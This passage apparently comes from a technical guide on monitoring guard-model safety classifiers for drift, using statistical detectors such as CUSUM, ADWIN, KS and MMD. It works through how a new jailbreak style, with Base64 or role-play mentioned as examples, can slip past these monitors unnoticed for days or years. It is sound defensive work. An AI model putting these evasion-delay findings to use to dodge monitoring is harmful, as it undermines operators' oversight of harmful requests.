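Sethi and Kantardzic designed the drift detector MD3 to ignore drift that doesn't reduce a classifier's accuracy. In six datasets, they shuffled the quarter of the features that mattered least for classification, which hardly affected accuracy. A detector that compared the distributions of all features raised at least one alarm on every dataset, while MD3 raised none. On four datasets of spam, phishing and network intrusions, MD3 needed 88% fewer labels than a method that checked every prediction, and its final accuracy was about one percentage point lower.

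The synthetic tests also include a harmful change that MD3 missed. The error rate rose by 0.5, but margin density changed by no more than 0.05 because the data had moved to places where the classifier was confidently wrong. Sethi and Kantardzic consider this rare in practice, since it requires a drastic change in all the features at once. It may be less rare with text, where encoding a request in Base64 changes almost every character.

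The missed attacks in Biswas's tests scored close to zero, far below a margin of 0.25 to 0.75. Lowering the margin to surround a low cut-off would include some of them, but also many harmless requests.

Guard models differ in how often they make confident errors. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) measures the share of test examples that a model gets wrong with more than 90% confidence. Qwen3Guard was among the strongest classifiers in the comparison, but made substantially more of these errors than the paper's own model, LLaDA-Guard. An operator can run the same test on labeled attacks before relying on margin density, which will be of little use if most of the classifier's misses are confident.

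### Estimating error rates without labels

Label-free performance estimation attempts to calculate a classifier's accuracy on new data, which would be more useful than knowing that the data has changed. Garg and colleagues introduced a widely used method, Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC). It starts with labeled past data and finds a confidence level *t* such that the share of examples below *t* equals the classifier's error rate:

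*P*_past(confidence < *t*) = error rate on past data

The estimated error rate on new data is then the share of new examples with confidence below the same *t*. On image and text benchmarks, ATC's estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

But overall accuracy is the wrong quantity for a guard model. In the illustrative service, the new style nearly triples misses, but total errors rise from 1,019 to 1,058 per million requests, so accuracy falls only from 99.898% to 99.894%. ATC also counts a confident miss as a correct answer.

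Checking average calibration, the match between scores and the actual frequency of harm, does not solve this. One detector in Biswas's study had a calibration error of 0.907 on attacks alone. On a mixture of attacks and harmless documents, its error was 0.062, which looks acceptable only because the harmless documents dominated the average.

Every estimation method also depends on an assumption about what has changed. Importance weighting, for example, gives more weight to labeled past examples that resemble current traffic. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that this method makes the common assumption that *p(y|x)*, the probability of a label given an input, stays the same. The method also needs similar past examples to reweight, and there are none for a completely new jailbreak style.

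A small invented example shows how much the assumption matters. In a labeled sample of past requests, half are harmful. Role-play appears in 80% of the harmful requests and 20% of the harmless ones. A crude guard model flags all role-play and nothing else, so it misses 20% of harmful requests. Later, the share of requests with role-play rises from 50% to 68%. There are two simple explanations:

- If each kind of text is as likely to be harmful as before, harmful requests now make up 60.8% of the traffic and the miss rate has fallen to 10.5%.
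- If harmful and harmless requests are worded as before but harmful ones are more common, they now make up 80% of the traffic and the miss rate is still 20%.

The unlabeled data are the same in both cases. Garg and colleagues use a similar example to prove that no single method can estimate accuracy correctly under both assumptions.

Recent methods add information from outside the classifier's scores. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combines the classifier's predictions with those of a general-purpose model, then measures how closely the classifier agrees with the combination. The method gives more weight to confident predictions, so a confidently wrong classifier might still dominate the result. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) uses disagreement between models to detect changes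 that harm performance while ignoring harmless ones. Its statistical guarantees hold only under certain assumptions, and its tests used synthetic, image and healthcare data.

Sandoval and Topcu developed their method specifically for safety classifiers. They train small classifiers, called probes, to predict from a guard model's internal activations whether its verdict is wrong. One probe handles "safe" verdicts, where any error is a miss, and another handles "unsafe" verdicts, where any error is a false positive. If the probes are well calibrated for current traffic, averaging their predictions gives an estimate of each error rate. Because the probes use internal activations, they may detect a miss even when the guard model gives a harmful request a very low harm score.

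On test data, the probes' calibration error was 0.011 to 0.014. That is small for benchmarks with many harmful examples but too large for estimating the miss rate in the illustrative service, where misses make up only 0.006% of unflagged requests after the change. Even an average error of one percentage point would be far larger than that rate. The probes are more useful for detecting a rise, since a constant error cancels out when the operator compares current predictions with earlier ones. Sandoval and Topcu use them this way, and acknowledge that some changes in accuracy could leave the monitored counts unchanged.

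A few human labels can correct a model's estimates. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) combines a small number of true labels with many model-made ones. The basic technique averages the model's labels over all the traffic, then adds the average difference between the true and model-made labels in the human-checked sample. This removes the model's bias on average, but the correction is unreliable when random samples contain a miss only about once in 17 days, as in the illustrative service. Reviewers there would have to read about 100,000 requests sampled at random from all traffic to collect 100 harmful ones.

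### Several monitors at once

Operators can monitor several signals and raise an alarm when any of them crosses a threshold. Xin, Cai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *DriftGuard* on toxicity classifiers, which recognise abusive comments. They used five kinds of monitor, two of which have two versions, to compare a batch of new comments with a reference batch.

The first test used a classifier trained on early data from Civil Comments, a collection of comments from news sites, and applied it to comments from 2017. The second used a classifier trained on another collection, Jigsaw, and applied it to DynaHate, a set of hate speech examples collected to challenge classifiers. Asterisks mark the values that triggered an alarm.

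| Monitor | Quantity compared | Civil Comments | DynaHate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global text drift | Distance between frequencies of short character sequences | 0.0775 | 0.2796 |
| Identity-based harm | Share of comments attacking an identity group | +0.0325* | Unavailable |
| Identity-based harm | Mean identity-attack score | +0.0313* | Unavailable |
| Uncertainty | Mean entropy, which is highest for scores of 0.5 | +0.0065 | +0.2188* |
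| Toxic risk | Mean toxicity score | −0.0007 | +0.1409* |
| Toxic risk | Share of comments flagged as toxic | −0.0011 | +0.1653* |
| Miss risk | Share of all comments that are toxic and missed | +0.0123* | +0.1311* |

An overall measure can miss a change in one kind of harm. On Civil Comments, attacks on identity groups became more common, but the global text distance stayed far below its alarm threshold of 0.30. On DynaHate, the global text distance stopped just short of the threshold, while the monitors based on the classifier's outputs rose sharply. A threshold of 0.25 would have triggered an alarm on DynaHate, so that failure was largely due to the choice of threshold.

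Xin and colleagues conclude that safety-specific monitors detect risks that measures of global drift miss. Their Civil Comments results are less encouraging for a live service, because none of the monitors that needed only the text or the classifier's outputs raised an alarm. The identity monitors used annotations that came with the dataset, and the miss-risk monitor used the true toxicity labels. The miss-risk monitor can also rise when toxic comments become more common, even if the classifier misses the same proportion of them.

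On DynaHate, the monitors that needed no labels raised alarms, and the classifier caught only 71% of toxic comments. But the new data differed from the training data in source, style and possibly the proportion of toxic comments. The test therefore shows that these monitors can detect a complete change of dataset, which is much easier than detecting 50 new attacks among a million requests.

Xin and colleagues suggest that a live system could replace the true labels with delayed reviews, lists of high-risk words or disagreement between models, but they tested none of these. For the illustrative service, reviewing disagreements is the most promising substitute, because about 1,000 texts a day would be enough to reveal the new style if the second classifier recognises it.

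## Detectors that follow one running number

An operator can reduce most of these signals to a single series of numbers, such as a daily flag count, a daily mean score, or a 1 for each mistaken verdict and a 0 for each correct one. Many drift detectors need only this series. They store a few values instead of the traffic, update them when a new number arrives, and raise an alarm when the result crosses a threshold. The oldest come from industrial quality control in the 1950s. Several later ones need the correct label for every item, which makes them hard to use on a guard model.

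### CUSUM and Page–Hinkley

The simplest rule raises an alarm when one day's figure is far from normal, for example by three standard deviations. Lecture slides from the University of the Aegean explain that this is fine for large, sudden shifts but throws away the evidence from earlier days. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed adding up the deviations instead. Page's method, the cumulative sum or CUSUM, has four steps for each new figure:

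1. Subtract the figure from its normal mean and divide by the normal standard deviation. The result, *z*ₜ, is positive when the figure is low.
2. Subtract an allowance *k*, which keeps small random deviations from adding up.
3. Add the result to the running sum, and reset the sum to zero if it is now negative.
4. Raise an alarm if the sum exceeds a threshold *h*.

In one line, the sum is

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *z*ₜ − *k*), with an alarm when *S*ₜ > *h*.

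This version detects a fall. To detect a rise as well, the operator runs a second sum with the sign of *z*ₜ reversed.

While nothing changes, *z*ₜ averages zero and the allowance *k* pulls the sum back towards zero. After a lasting fall of *d* standard deviations, the sum grows by about *d* − *k* per step and crosses the threshold *h* after roughly *h*/(*d* − *k*) steps. Operators usually set *k* to half the change they most want to catch. Raising *h* reduces false alarms but delays detection. CUSUM is best at detecting small, persistent shifts, and has optimality properties for a shift of the size it was tuned to.

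CUSUM requires the normal mean in advance. The Page–Hinkley test, a variant of CUSUM, estimates it from the stream. Dara and Cavus (2024), in *From XAI to MLOps*, describe a version with a forgetting factor α, which gradually reduces the influence of old data. With *k* and *h* in the same roles as before, but in the units of the data, it detects a rise as follows:

- running mean: *x̄*ₜ = *x̄*ₜ₋₁ + (*x*ₜ − *x̄*ₜ₋₁)/*t*
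- running sum: *S*ₜ = max(0, α*S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ − *x̄*ₜ − *k*), with an alarm when *S*ₜ > *h*

The test is convenient for a new service that doesn't yet know its normal level, but the running mean absorbs part of the change. In the illustrative service, if monitoring began 30 days before daily flags fell by 39, the mean would be 11 lower 12 days after the fall, making the remaining deviation smaller. A very slow drift can shift the mean along with it and never trigger an alarm.

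### CUSUM on the illustrative service

The illustrative service normally flags 1,979 requests a day, with a standard deviation of about 44.5. The new jailbreak style lowers the count by 39, or 0.88 standard deviations. With *k* = 0.44 and *h* = 5, the sum grows by about 0.44 a day and reaches the threshold after a little over 11 days, so a daily check at the end of the day raises the alarm on day 12.

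| Days since the change | Sum, if flags fall by exactly 39 every day | Extra misses so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.44 | 39 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 78 |
| 4 | 1.75 | 156 |
| 8 | 3.49 | 312 |
| 11 | 4.80 | 429 |
| 12 | 5.24 (alarm) | 468 |

A rule that waits for a single day three standard deviations below normal would take about 59 days on average to raise an alarm, with a broadly similar number of false alarms. CUSUM therefore raises an alarm much sooner using the same daily count, although 468 additional harmful requests get through before it does.

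Real daily counts vary, so the alarm could easily come after five days or more than three weeks. The calculation also assumes that flags follow a Poisson distribution. If weekends and holidays doubled the standard deviation to 89, a fall of 39 would be only 0.44 standard deviations, which equals the allowance, so the sum would no longer grow on average. The operator could correct for the day of the week or halve *k*, but halving *k* would double the expected delay and produce more false alarms.

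A small rise in familiar attacks can completely hide the fall in flags. The guard model flags 98% of such attacks, so 40 extra attacks a day add 39 flags and bring the total back to 1,979. The sum then stays close to zero while the guard model misses 60 harmful requests a day instead of 20. Even 20 extra attacks, a 2% increase, would reduce the fall to about 0.44 standard deviations. An alarm would then depend on random variation and take about 38 days on average.

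Growth in ordinary traffic causes the same problem. Another 39,000 harmless requests a day, a 4% increase, also add 39 flags. Monitoring flags per million requests instead of the daily count does not help. This growth alone would lower that rate from 1,979 to 1,942, almost the same fall as the new jailbreak style causes, so the operator would get a false alarm.

The direction of a change is ambiguous too, since flags also fall when some attackers leave. If the 50 new attacks were added to the old ones, flags would rise by 10 a day, or only 0.22 standard deviations. That is below the allowance of a CUSUM for rises, so neither the sum for rises nor the sum for falls would grow on average, even though misses had tripled.

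### Exponentially weighted averages

CUSUM gives every day since its last reset the same weight. An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) gives recent figures more weight and lets older ones fade:

*Z*ₜ = (1 − λ) *Z*ₜ₋₁ + λ*x*ₜ

The weight λ lies between 0 and 1. S. W. Roberts introduced the method in 1959, according to *Optimal Design and Analysis of the Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Chart* (2013), which adds that it can be as powerful as CUSUM at detecting a shift in the mean of normally distributed data. To detect a rise, the chart raises an alarm when

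*Z*ₜ > μ₀ + *L*σ_Z, where σ_Z = σ √( λ/(2 − λ) · (1 − (1 − λ)²ᵗ) ).

Here μ₀ and σ are the normal mean and standard deviation of the series, and σ_Z is the standard deviation of the weighted average. A higher *L* reduces false alarms but delays detection. The detector signals a fall when *Z*ₜ < μ₀ − *L*σ_Z.

λ determines which changes the chart can detect. *An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* (2025) gives a typical range of 0.15 to 0.25, but that is too high for the illustrative service. With λ = 0.2 and *L* = 3, the average has to fall by 44.5 flags to trigger an alarm, so 39 fewer flags a day cannot trigger one unless random variation lowers the average further. With λ = 0.1, the required fall is 31 flags, which the average reaches after about 15 days. A small λ is therefore better for slight, lasting changes, and a large one is better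 for bigger changes that need a quick response.

In *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Charts for Detecting Concept Drift*, Ross, Adams and colleagues (2012) adapted the chart to a classifier's errors. They set *x*ₜ to 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a correct one, and replaced μ₀ with the average error rate since monitoring began. The right *L* depends on that error rate, so they calculated values of *L* in advance and fitted formulas that the detector can use as it runs.

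Those formulas cover error rates from 1% to 100%. The illustrative guard model makes errors on about 0.1% of requests and flags about 0.2%, so an operator could not use the formulas and would have to repeat the simulations for much lower rates. The method was also designed mainly for abrupt changes. When Ross and colleagues made the correct labels switch gradually over 100 items, it still gave acceptable results, but a method that compares two classifiers and needs more computation did better.

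### Detectors that need every label

The Drift Detection Method (DDM), which Gama, Medas and colleagues (2004), in *Learning with Drift Detection*, introduced, has become the model for many later detectors. It monitors a classifier's error rate. After *i* predictions, it calculates the share that were wrong, *p*ᵢ, and the standard deviation of that share:

*s*ᵢ = √( *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)/*i* )

It stores the values *p*_min and *s*_min from the point at which *p*ᵢ + *s*ᵢ was lowest, then applies two thresholds:

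- warning: *p*ᵢ + *s*ᵢ ≥ *p*_min + 2*s*_min
- drift: *p*ᵢ + *s*ᵢ ≥ *p*_min + 3*s*_min

The multipliers 2 and 3 set the balance between delay and false alarms. The system saves the items that arrive after the warning and trains a new classifier on them if the drift threshold is also crossed.

In the original tests, DDM worked well on large, sudden changes. On one artificial dataset, it reduced a neural network's final error rate from 48.9% to 1.9%. All the correct labels in that dataset reverse at the change, so a classifier that was nearly always right becomes nearly always wrong. A rise in a guard model's miss rate from 2% to 5.9% is much harder to detect. Gama and colleagues also reported no alarms on census data that they expected to be stable, but *What Changed?* (Oda, 2026) found that DDM, at its default settings, raised false alarms in 80% of runs on unchanging data.

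DDM also becomes slower to detect drift over time, because *p*ᵢ averages all errors since the last drift. *Recurring Concept Meta-learning for Evolving Data Streams* (2019) notes this loss of sensitivity over long periods. By a simple calculation, if a classifier's error rate doubles from 2% to 4% after 10,000 labeled items, DDM needs about 1,600 more to raise an alarm, compared with about 14,000 more if the change comes after a million items. A later version, the Reactive Drift Detection Method (RDDM), reduces this problem by periodically discarding old items.

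In 2006 Manuel Baena-García and colleagues proposed the Early Drift Detection Method (EDDM) to detect gradual changes sooner. It monitors the number of items between one error and the next, which shrinks as errors become more frequent. It keeps the mean gap *p*′ and its standard deviation *s*′, and stores the values from when *p*′ + 2*s*′ was highest. The detector then calculates

(*p*′ + 2*s*′) / (*p*′_max + 2*s*′_max)

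and gives a warning when this ratio falls below 0.95 and a drift alarm when it falls below 0.90. Lowering these limits reduces false alarms but delays detection.

Khan and Sadaoui point out that EDDM is sensitive to noise. If errors occur at random, the gaps between them have a standard deviation about equal to their mean, so EDDM raises an alarm once the average gap falls just 10% below its peak. An average of 100 such gaps varies by about 10% by chance alone. In Oda's tests, EDDM raised a false alarm in every run on unchanging data.

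*Detecting concept drift using statistical testing* (Nishida and Yamauchi, 2007) introduced STEPD, which compares a classifier's accuracy on a short recent window, typically 30 items, with its accuracy on the items before that window. STEPD applies a test of equal proportions and raises an alarm when the *p*-value falls below a set level, often 0.003. Lowering that level reduces false alarms but delays detection. The short window suits sudden, large changes, but at an error rate of 2%, 30 items would contain an average of only 0.6 errors, too few for the test's usual approximation. Later variants use Fisher's exact test when counts are this small.

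All these methods were built for streams where the correct label for each prediction arrives soon afterward. Gama and colleagues describe a model that makes a decision and then receives feedback from its environment, and Ross and colleagues also assume immediate feedback. Late labels delay the alarm. Oda tested a different detector, which partly relies on labels, and found that its detection delay rose from 1,300 items to 2,300 when labels came 1,000 items late, and to 3,300 when they came 2,000 items late. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, consider it impractical to monitor performance when labels take a long time to arrive. Most of a guard model's verdicts never receive a correct label.

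### HDDM, ADWIN and SEED

The thresholds in DDM rely on approximations that work for a stream of errors. Hoeffding's inequality provides a threshold for independent values within a fixed range, whatever their distribution. For *n* values between 0 and 1, the probability that their average exceeds its true mean by ε or more is at most exp(−2*n*ε²). A detector can therefore ignore differences that chance could plausibly explain and react to larger ones.

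Frías-Blanco, Campo-Ávila and colleagues (2015), in *Online and Non-Parametric Drift Detection Methods Based on Hoeffding’s Bounds*, used this idea in two detectors. The first, HDDM-A, compares ordinary averages and suits sudden changes. To detect a rise, it works in three steps:

1. It keeps the number of values so far, *n*, and their average, *x̄*.
2. It remembers the earlier point at which the average plus its Hoeffding margin was lowest. The count and average at that point are *n*_min and *x̄*_min.
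3. It raises an alarm when *x̄* − *x̄*_min ≥ √( (*n* − *n*_min)/*n*_min · ln(1/α)/(2*n*) ).

The setting α limits the probability of a false alarm in a single comparison, so a smaller α means fewer false alarms but slower detection. Because the detector tests the stream after every value, the chance of at least one false alarm over a long period is higher than α. scikit-multiflow's Python implementation, *skmultiflow.drift_detection.HDDM_A*, defaults to 0.001 for an alarm and 0.005 for a warning, and can monitor both rises and falls.

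The second detector, HDDM-W, compares exponentially weighted averages, so it suits gradual changes better. Its threshold comes from McDiarmid's inequality, a generalisation of Hoeffding's that allows for unequal weights. Frías-Blanco and colleagues show that the sum of the squared weights in such an average approaches λ/(2 − λ). At the default λ of 0.05 and an α of 0.001, the average must therefore move by at least 0.30 to trigger an alarm. With these settings, HDDM-W could never detect a fall from a flag rate of 0.2%, even if flags stopped.

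Adaptive windowing (ADWIN) avoids fixing the length of the comparison in advance. Bifet and Gavaldà (2007), in *Learning from time-changing data with adaptive windowing*, designed it to keep a long window of past values while the data is stable and shorten the window after a change. For each new value, ADWIN does the following:

1. It adds the value to the window.
2. It considers different places to cut the window into an older part with *n*₀ values and a newer part with *n*₁ values.
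3. It raises an alarm if the averages of the two parts differ by more than a threshold ε.
4. It then drops the oldest data and repeats the test until no cut shows a significant difference.

The threshold for a cut is

ε = √( ln(4*n*/δ)/(2*m*) ), where *n* = *n*₀ + *n*₁ and 1/*m* = 1/*n*₀ + 1/*n*₁.

The operator chooses δ, and a smaller value reduces false alarms but lengthens the delay before detection. Suppose δ is 0.002 and the average rises from 0.10 to 0.25 after 1,000 values. After 200 new values, the threshold is 0.21, which is above the difference of 0.15, so ADWIN raises no alarm. After 500, the threshold is just under 0.15 and ADWIN raises an alarm. Smaller changes take more data to detect, so ADWIN can detect both sudden and gradual drift. It stores summaries of groups of values instead of every value, which saves time and memory.

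*From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* (2022), a survey of drift detectors, describes SEED as an adaptation of ADWIN. SEED monitors whether predictions are correct and compares the averages of an older and a newer part of a window. Its threshold combines Hoeffding's inequality with a Bonferroni correction, which makes each comparison stricter to account for the number of comparisons. As in ADWIN, a confidence setting controls the tradeoff between detection delay and false alarms, and the method suits lasting changes in the average. SEED and STEPD were among the best detectors in the benchmark by Cerqueira and colleagues, but that benchmark used labelled streams.

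Hoeffding's inequality makes detection slow when events are rare, because it has to hold for every distribution of values between 0 and 1, including one that is 0 half the time and 1 the other half. That distribution has a variance of 0.25, about 127 times the variance of the illustrative service's flags. To detect a fall of 39 flags per million requests, ADWIN with the threshold above would need about ten billion requests after the change, or 27 years of traffic. A version of the bound that used the observed variance would still need more than two months. CUSUM takes about 11 days because it relies on an estimate of how much flags normally vary, and that estimate may be wrong.

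### Working with few labels or none

Most of these detectors can run on any suitable series, whether or not it comes from labels. Dara and Cavus note that Page–Hinkley does not have to wait for a prediction's true value. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* describes a method that applies CUSUM to a classifier's confidence. An operator could also give DDM a stream of flags instead of errors. DDM only detects rises, however, so to catch a fall in flags the operator would have to count the requests that passed.

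| Detector | Input | What it stores | Main setting | Change it suits | Needs labels? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUSUM | Counts, scores or errors with a known normal level | One sum | *h* | Small, lasting shifts | No |
| Page–Hinkley | Counts, scores or errors | Running mean and one sum | *h* | Lasting shifts from an unknown level | No |
| EWMA | Counts, scores or errors | One weighted average | *L* | Small or large shifts, depending on λ | Only when monitoring errors |
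| DDM | Errors | Error rate and its lowest level | Number of standard deviations | Sudden rises in errors | Yes |
| EDDM | Gaps between errors | Mean gap, its deviation and their peak | Ratio limit | Gradual rises in errors | Yes |
| HDDM-A | Values in a fixed range | Current average and one earlier average | α | Sudden shifts | Only when monitoring errors |
| HDDM-W | Values in a fixed range | Weighted averages | α | Gradual shifts | Only when monitoring errors |
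| ADWIN | Values in a fixed range | A window of variable length | δ | Sudden or gradual shifts | Only when monitoring errors |
| STEPD | Correct and wrong predictions | A recent window and earlier totals | Significance level | Sudden, large shifts | Yes |
| SEED | Correct and wrong predictions | A window in two parts | Confidence level | Lasting shifts in accuracy | Yes, in its usual form |

Researchers disagree about how much a detector loses by monitoring only errors. Ross and colleagues argue that drift that leaves the error rate unchanged is rare and not a priority, since the classifier still works. In *Early Concept Drift Detection via Prediction Uncertainty*, Lu, Lu and colleagues argue that the error rate may stay constant early in a drift that later does damage, so they monitor the classifier's uncertainty instead. Like margin density, this would do little to reveal attacks that a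 guard model confidently labels safe.

A guard model's overall error rate barely reflects its misses, so it is a poor measure to monitor even when every request is labeled. *From Concept Drift to Model Degradation* covers two alternatives. One version of DDM tracks the share of the rarer class that the classifier catches, which for a guard model is 100% minus the miss rate. Linear Four Rates tracks the rates of correct and wrong predictions separately for each class.

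Reviewing the flags provides some of these labels. If staff read every flagged request in the illustrative service, they can count the 980 harmful ones each day and leave out the 999 false positives. The new style lowers this count by 39, the same as for total flags, but the standard deviation is only 31, so the fall is 1.25 standard deviations instead of 0.88. With *k* set to half that fall and *h* still at 5, CUSUM would raise an alarm after about 8 days instead of 11. The reviews also help explain a rise in flags. If harmless users take up a new subject and add 990 flags a day, the share of flags that are false positives rises from 50% to 67%, whereas a wave of familiar attacks would lower it.

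Misses require labels for unflagged requests, and staff can check only a small sample of those. CUSUM has a form for rare counts like these. If reviewers normally find *r*₀ misses a day and would find *r*₁ after the change, then on a day when they find *x*ₜ the sum becomes

*S*ₜ = max(0, *S*ₜ₋₁ + *x*ₜ ln(*r*₁/*r*₀) − (*r*₁ − *r*₀)).

Suppose reviewers read 1,000 randomly chosen unflagged requests a day. They would find an average of 0.020 misses a day before the change and 0.059 after it, so each miss adds 1.08 to the sum and each day subtracts 0.039. With a threshold of 4, an alarm would take about 160 days on average. By then, the guard model would have let through more than 6,000 additional harmful requests.

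If the same reviewers instead read the roughly 1,000 requests a day on which the classifier disagrees with a second one that recognises the new style, they would find 47 misses a day, up from 16. The sum would grow by about 20 on a typical day, and the alarm would come on the first day. The choice of sample matters far more here than the choice of detector.

*An Adaptive Sampling Framework for Detecting Localized Concept Drift under Label Scarcity* applies EWMA to the average of the few largest errors among the labeled items, rather than the average of all their errors. This keeps the many correct predictions from diluting the signal when a model starts to fail on one small group of inputs. A missed attack with a score near zero has an error close to 1, so it would stand out in this average if the sample included it.

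## Detectors that compare two batches of requests

A monitored number can stay the same while the traffic behind it changes. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues, 2023) describes how this can mislead a bank. One attribute of the bank's customers drifts towards lower predicted risk and another towards higher risk, and the two shifts cancel out in the average. An analyst who checks only the average wrongly concludes that the customers have not changed.

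Batch detectors compare the whole distribution of a window of recent requests with that of reference data. Statisticians call such comparisons two-sample tests. *Failing Loudly* (2018) describes a common procedure that reduces each item to a few numbers, then tests whether the two sets of numbers differ. For a guard model, the simplest number to use is its score, but an embedding keeps more information about the text.

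### Comparing scores

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares two sets of scores. Let *F*_ref(*s*) be the share of reference scores at or below *s*, and *F*_new(*s*) the same share in the window. The KS statistic is the largest gap between them:

*D* = maxₛ |*F*_new(*s*) − *F*_ref(*s*)|

If 90% of reference scores but only 75% of recent ones lie below 0.1, *D* is at least 0.15. For *w* recent scores and *n* reference scores, the gap is significant at the usual 5% level when

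*D* > 1.36 √(1/*w* + 1/*n*)

When the reference is much larger than the window of *w* requests, the gap has to exceed about 1.36/√*w*, or 0.043 for 1,000 requests. A smaller reference makes the test less sensitive. With 100 recent scores, the gap has to exceed 0.14 if the reference is very large, but 0.19 if the reference also contains only 100 scores.

A sliding-window version repeats the test as new requests arrive. Leong keeps the reference fixed and compares it with the latest 100 or 200 scores. Because the 5% level applies only to a single comparison, Leong sets the threshold by running the detector on 50 unchanged streams, recording the highest *D* in each, and taking the 97th percentile of those values.

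*Reactive Soft Prototype Computing for Concept Drift Streams* (2020) introduced a version called KSWIN, which has no frozen reference. As Dar and Cavus explain, KSWIN keeps the latest *n* values and compares the newest *r* with *r* values drawn at random from the older ones. The original settings are *n* = 300, *r* = 30 and a significance level α of 0.0001. The samples are deliberately small because a KS test on large samples detects trivial differences. But with samples this small, the largest gap between their cumulative distributions has to exceed √(−ln α/*r*), which is about 0.55, so KSWIN can't detect a change that affects fewer than half of the newest values, except by chance.

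The population stability index (PSI) is the standard measure in credit scoring. Banks have a similar problem to operators of guard models, because they may have to wait a year to find out which customers default. PSI takes three steps:

1. Divide the reference scores into *k* groups, often of equal size, and record the share *q*ⱼ in each.
2. Find the share *p*ⱼ of recent scores that falls into each group.
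3. Add up the differences: PSI = Σⱼ (*p*ⱼ − *q*ⱼ) ln(*p*ⱼ/*q*ⱼ).

*Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, gives a common rule of thumb. A PSI below 0.1 means a very slight change, 0.1 to 0.2 a minor one, and anything higher a significant one.

Du Pisanie and colleagues note that such rules are hard to justify statistically, but significance tests are also of doubtful use on very large samples. Both problems come from sample size. If nothing has changed and the reference is large, *w* × PSI approximately follows a chi-square distribution with *k* − 1 degrees of freedom. With ten groups and no change, a window of 100 requests has a PSI above 0.1 about a third of the time. In a window of a million requests, a PSI of 0.00002 is statistically significant.

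The rule of thumb is particularly unsuitable for rare events. Suppose the operator of the illustrative service sorts requests into two groups, flagged and unflagged. If daily flags fell from 1,979 to one, PSI would be only 0.015, a "very slight" change. An increase in flags would have to be about eighteenfold to bring PSI to 0.1. If flags stopped completely, *p*ⱼ would be zero and PSI infinite, so operators usually add a small constant to empty groups.

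### Comparing texts

The KS test handles one number at a time, but an embedding contains hundreds. Testing each dimension separately multiplies the chances of a false alarm, and can miss changes in how the dimensions vary together. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole embeddings. It uses a kernel, a function that measures the similarity of two texts, usually

*k*(*x*, *y*) = exp(−‖*x* − *y*‖²/2σ²)

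This is 1 for identical embeddings and close to 0 for very different ones. The squared discrepancy is then

MMD² = (average *k* within the reference) + (average *k* within the window) − 2 × (average *k* between the two)

If nothing has changed, a recent request is as similar to reference requests as it is to other recent ones, and the terms cancel. If requests on a new subject appear, recent requests resemble one another more than they resemble the reference requests, so MMD² rises. With this kernel, MMD is zero only if the two distributions are identical.

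The width σ determines which differences the test detects, and a common choice is the median distance between reference embeddings. To set the threshold, Leong repeatedly shuffles reference embeddings into two batches and measures how large MMD² becomes by chance.

Another approach is to train a classifier to tell old traffic from new. The operator labels reference requests 0 and recent requests 1, trains on some of each, and tests on the rest. If the classifier beats chance, a request's text carries some information about when it arrived, which is how Hinder and colleagues define drift. The test requests must be separate from the training requests because, with more dimensions than examples, even a linear classifier can perfectly separate the requests it was trained on when the two batches are random halves of the same traffic.

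D3, the Discriminative Drift Detector, applies this idea to a stream. Ömer Gözüaçık and colleagues proposed it in 2019. It works as follows:

1. Keep a window of recent items, and label the older part "old" and the smaller, newest part "new".
2. Train a simple classifier, such as logistic regression, to tell them apart.
3. Raise an alarm if its ROC-AUC reaches a limit, for example 0.7.
4. After an alarm, discard the old part. Otherwise, discard just enough of the oldest items to make room for the next ones.

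D3 carries no evidence from one comparison to the next. *E-Valuating Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (2022) combines classifier tests with e-values, measures of evidence that an operator can multiply across batches without invalidating the false alarm rate.

STUDD, a method by Vitor Cerqueira and colleagues, uses a second model instead of comparing batches. This "student" model learns to imitate the guard model's verdicts on reference traffic, which requires no human labels. An ordinary detector, such as Page–Hinkley, then monitors how often the two models disagree. More disagreement suggests that requests have moved away from the student's training data. But the student also learns the guard model's mistakes, so if both classify a new jailbreak style as safe, STUDD won't detect it.

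### Why rare requests disappear in a batch

All these methods weaken when new requests are a small part of the window. Suppose a share *m* comes from a new distribution *G* and the rest from the old distribution *F*. The difference between the window and the old traffic is then

[(1 − *m*)*F* + *mG*] − *F* = *m*(*G* − *F*)

The KS distance is therefore *m* times the distance between *G* and *F*. Since no KS distance exceeds 1, the diluted distance is at most *m*, however unusual the new requests are. Dilution limits the other tests in similar ways:

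- MMD also shrinks in proportion to *m*, so MMD² shrinks with *m*².
- PSI shrinks roughly with *m*² when *m* is small.
- The ROC-AUC of a classifier that tells old from new cannot exceed 0.5 + *m*/2 on average. With a limit of 0.7, D3 therefore needs at least 40% of its newest items to be of the new kind, unless chance helps.

In the illustrative service, 50 requests in a million use the new jailbreak style, so *m* = 0.00005. The critical value 1.36/√*w* falls that low only when the window holds (1.36/0.00005)², or about 740 million requests, which is two years of traffic.

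Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that the new attacks' scores don't overlap at all with those of the attacks they replaced. At the guard model's cut-off, the real change is 39 requests in a million. Detecting that change would take about 1.2 billion requests, or more than three years.

CUSUM needs about 12 days to detect the same change from the daily flag count. The KS test is less sensitive because it uses one threshold for all scores, which has to allow for random variation in the middle of the distribution. The number of requests that score below the median varies by about 500 a day by chance, while the number of flags varies by about 44. A fall of 39 is therefore much easier to detect in the flag count.

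A simple formula captures this. Suppose a detector counts only one kind of request, which normally makes up a small share *q* of traffic. Among *w* requests, the count has a standard deviation of about √(*qw*). If the change adds or removes *mw* requests of that kind, it reaches *z* standard deviations when

*w* ≈ *z*²*q*/*m*²

For flags, *q* is 0.00198 and *m* is 0.000039. The change then reaches three standard deviations after about 12 million requests, or 12 days, which is close to the CUSUM delay. Halving *q* halves the wait, as long as the counted requests still include the whole change.

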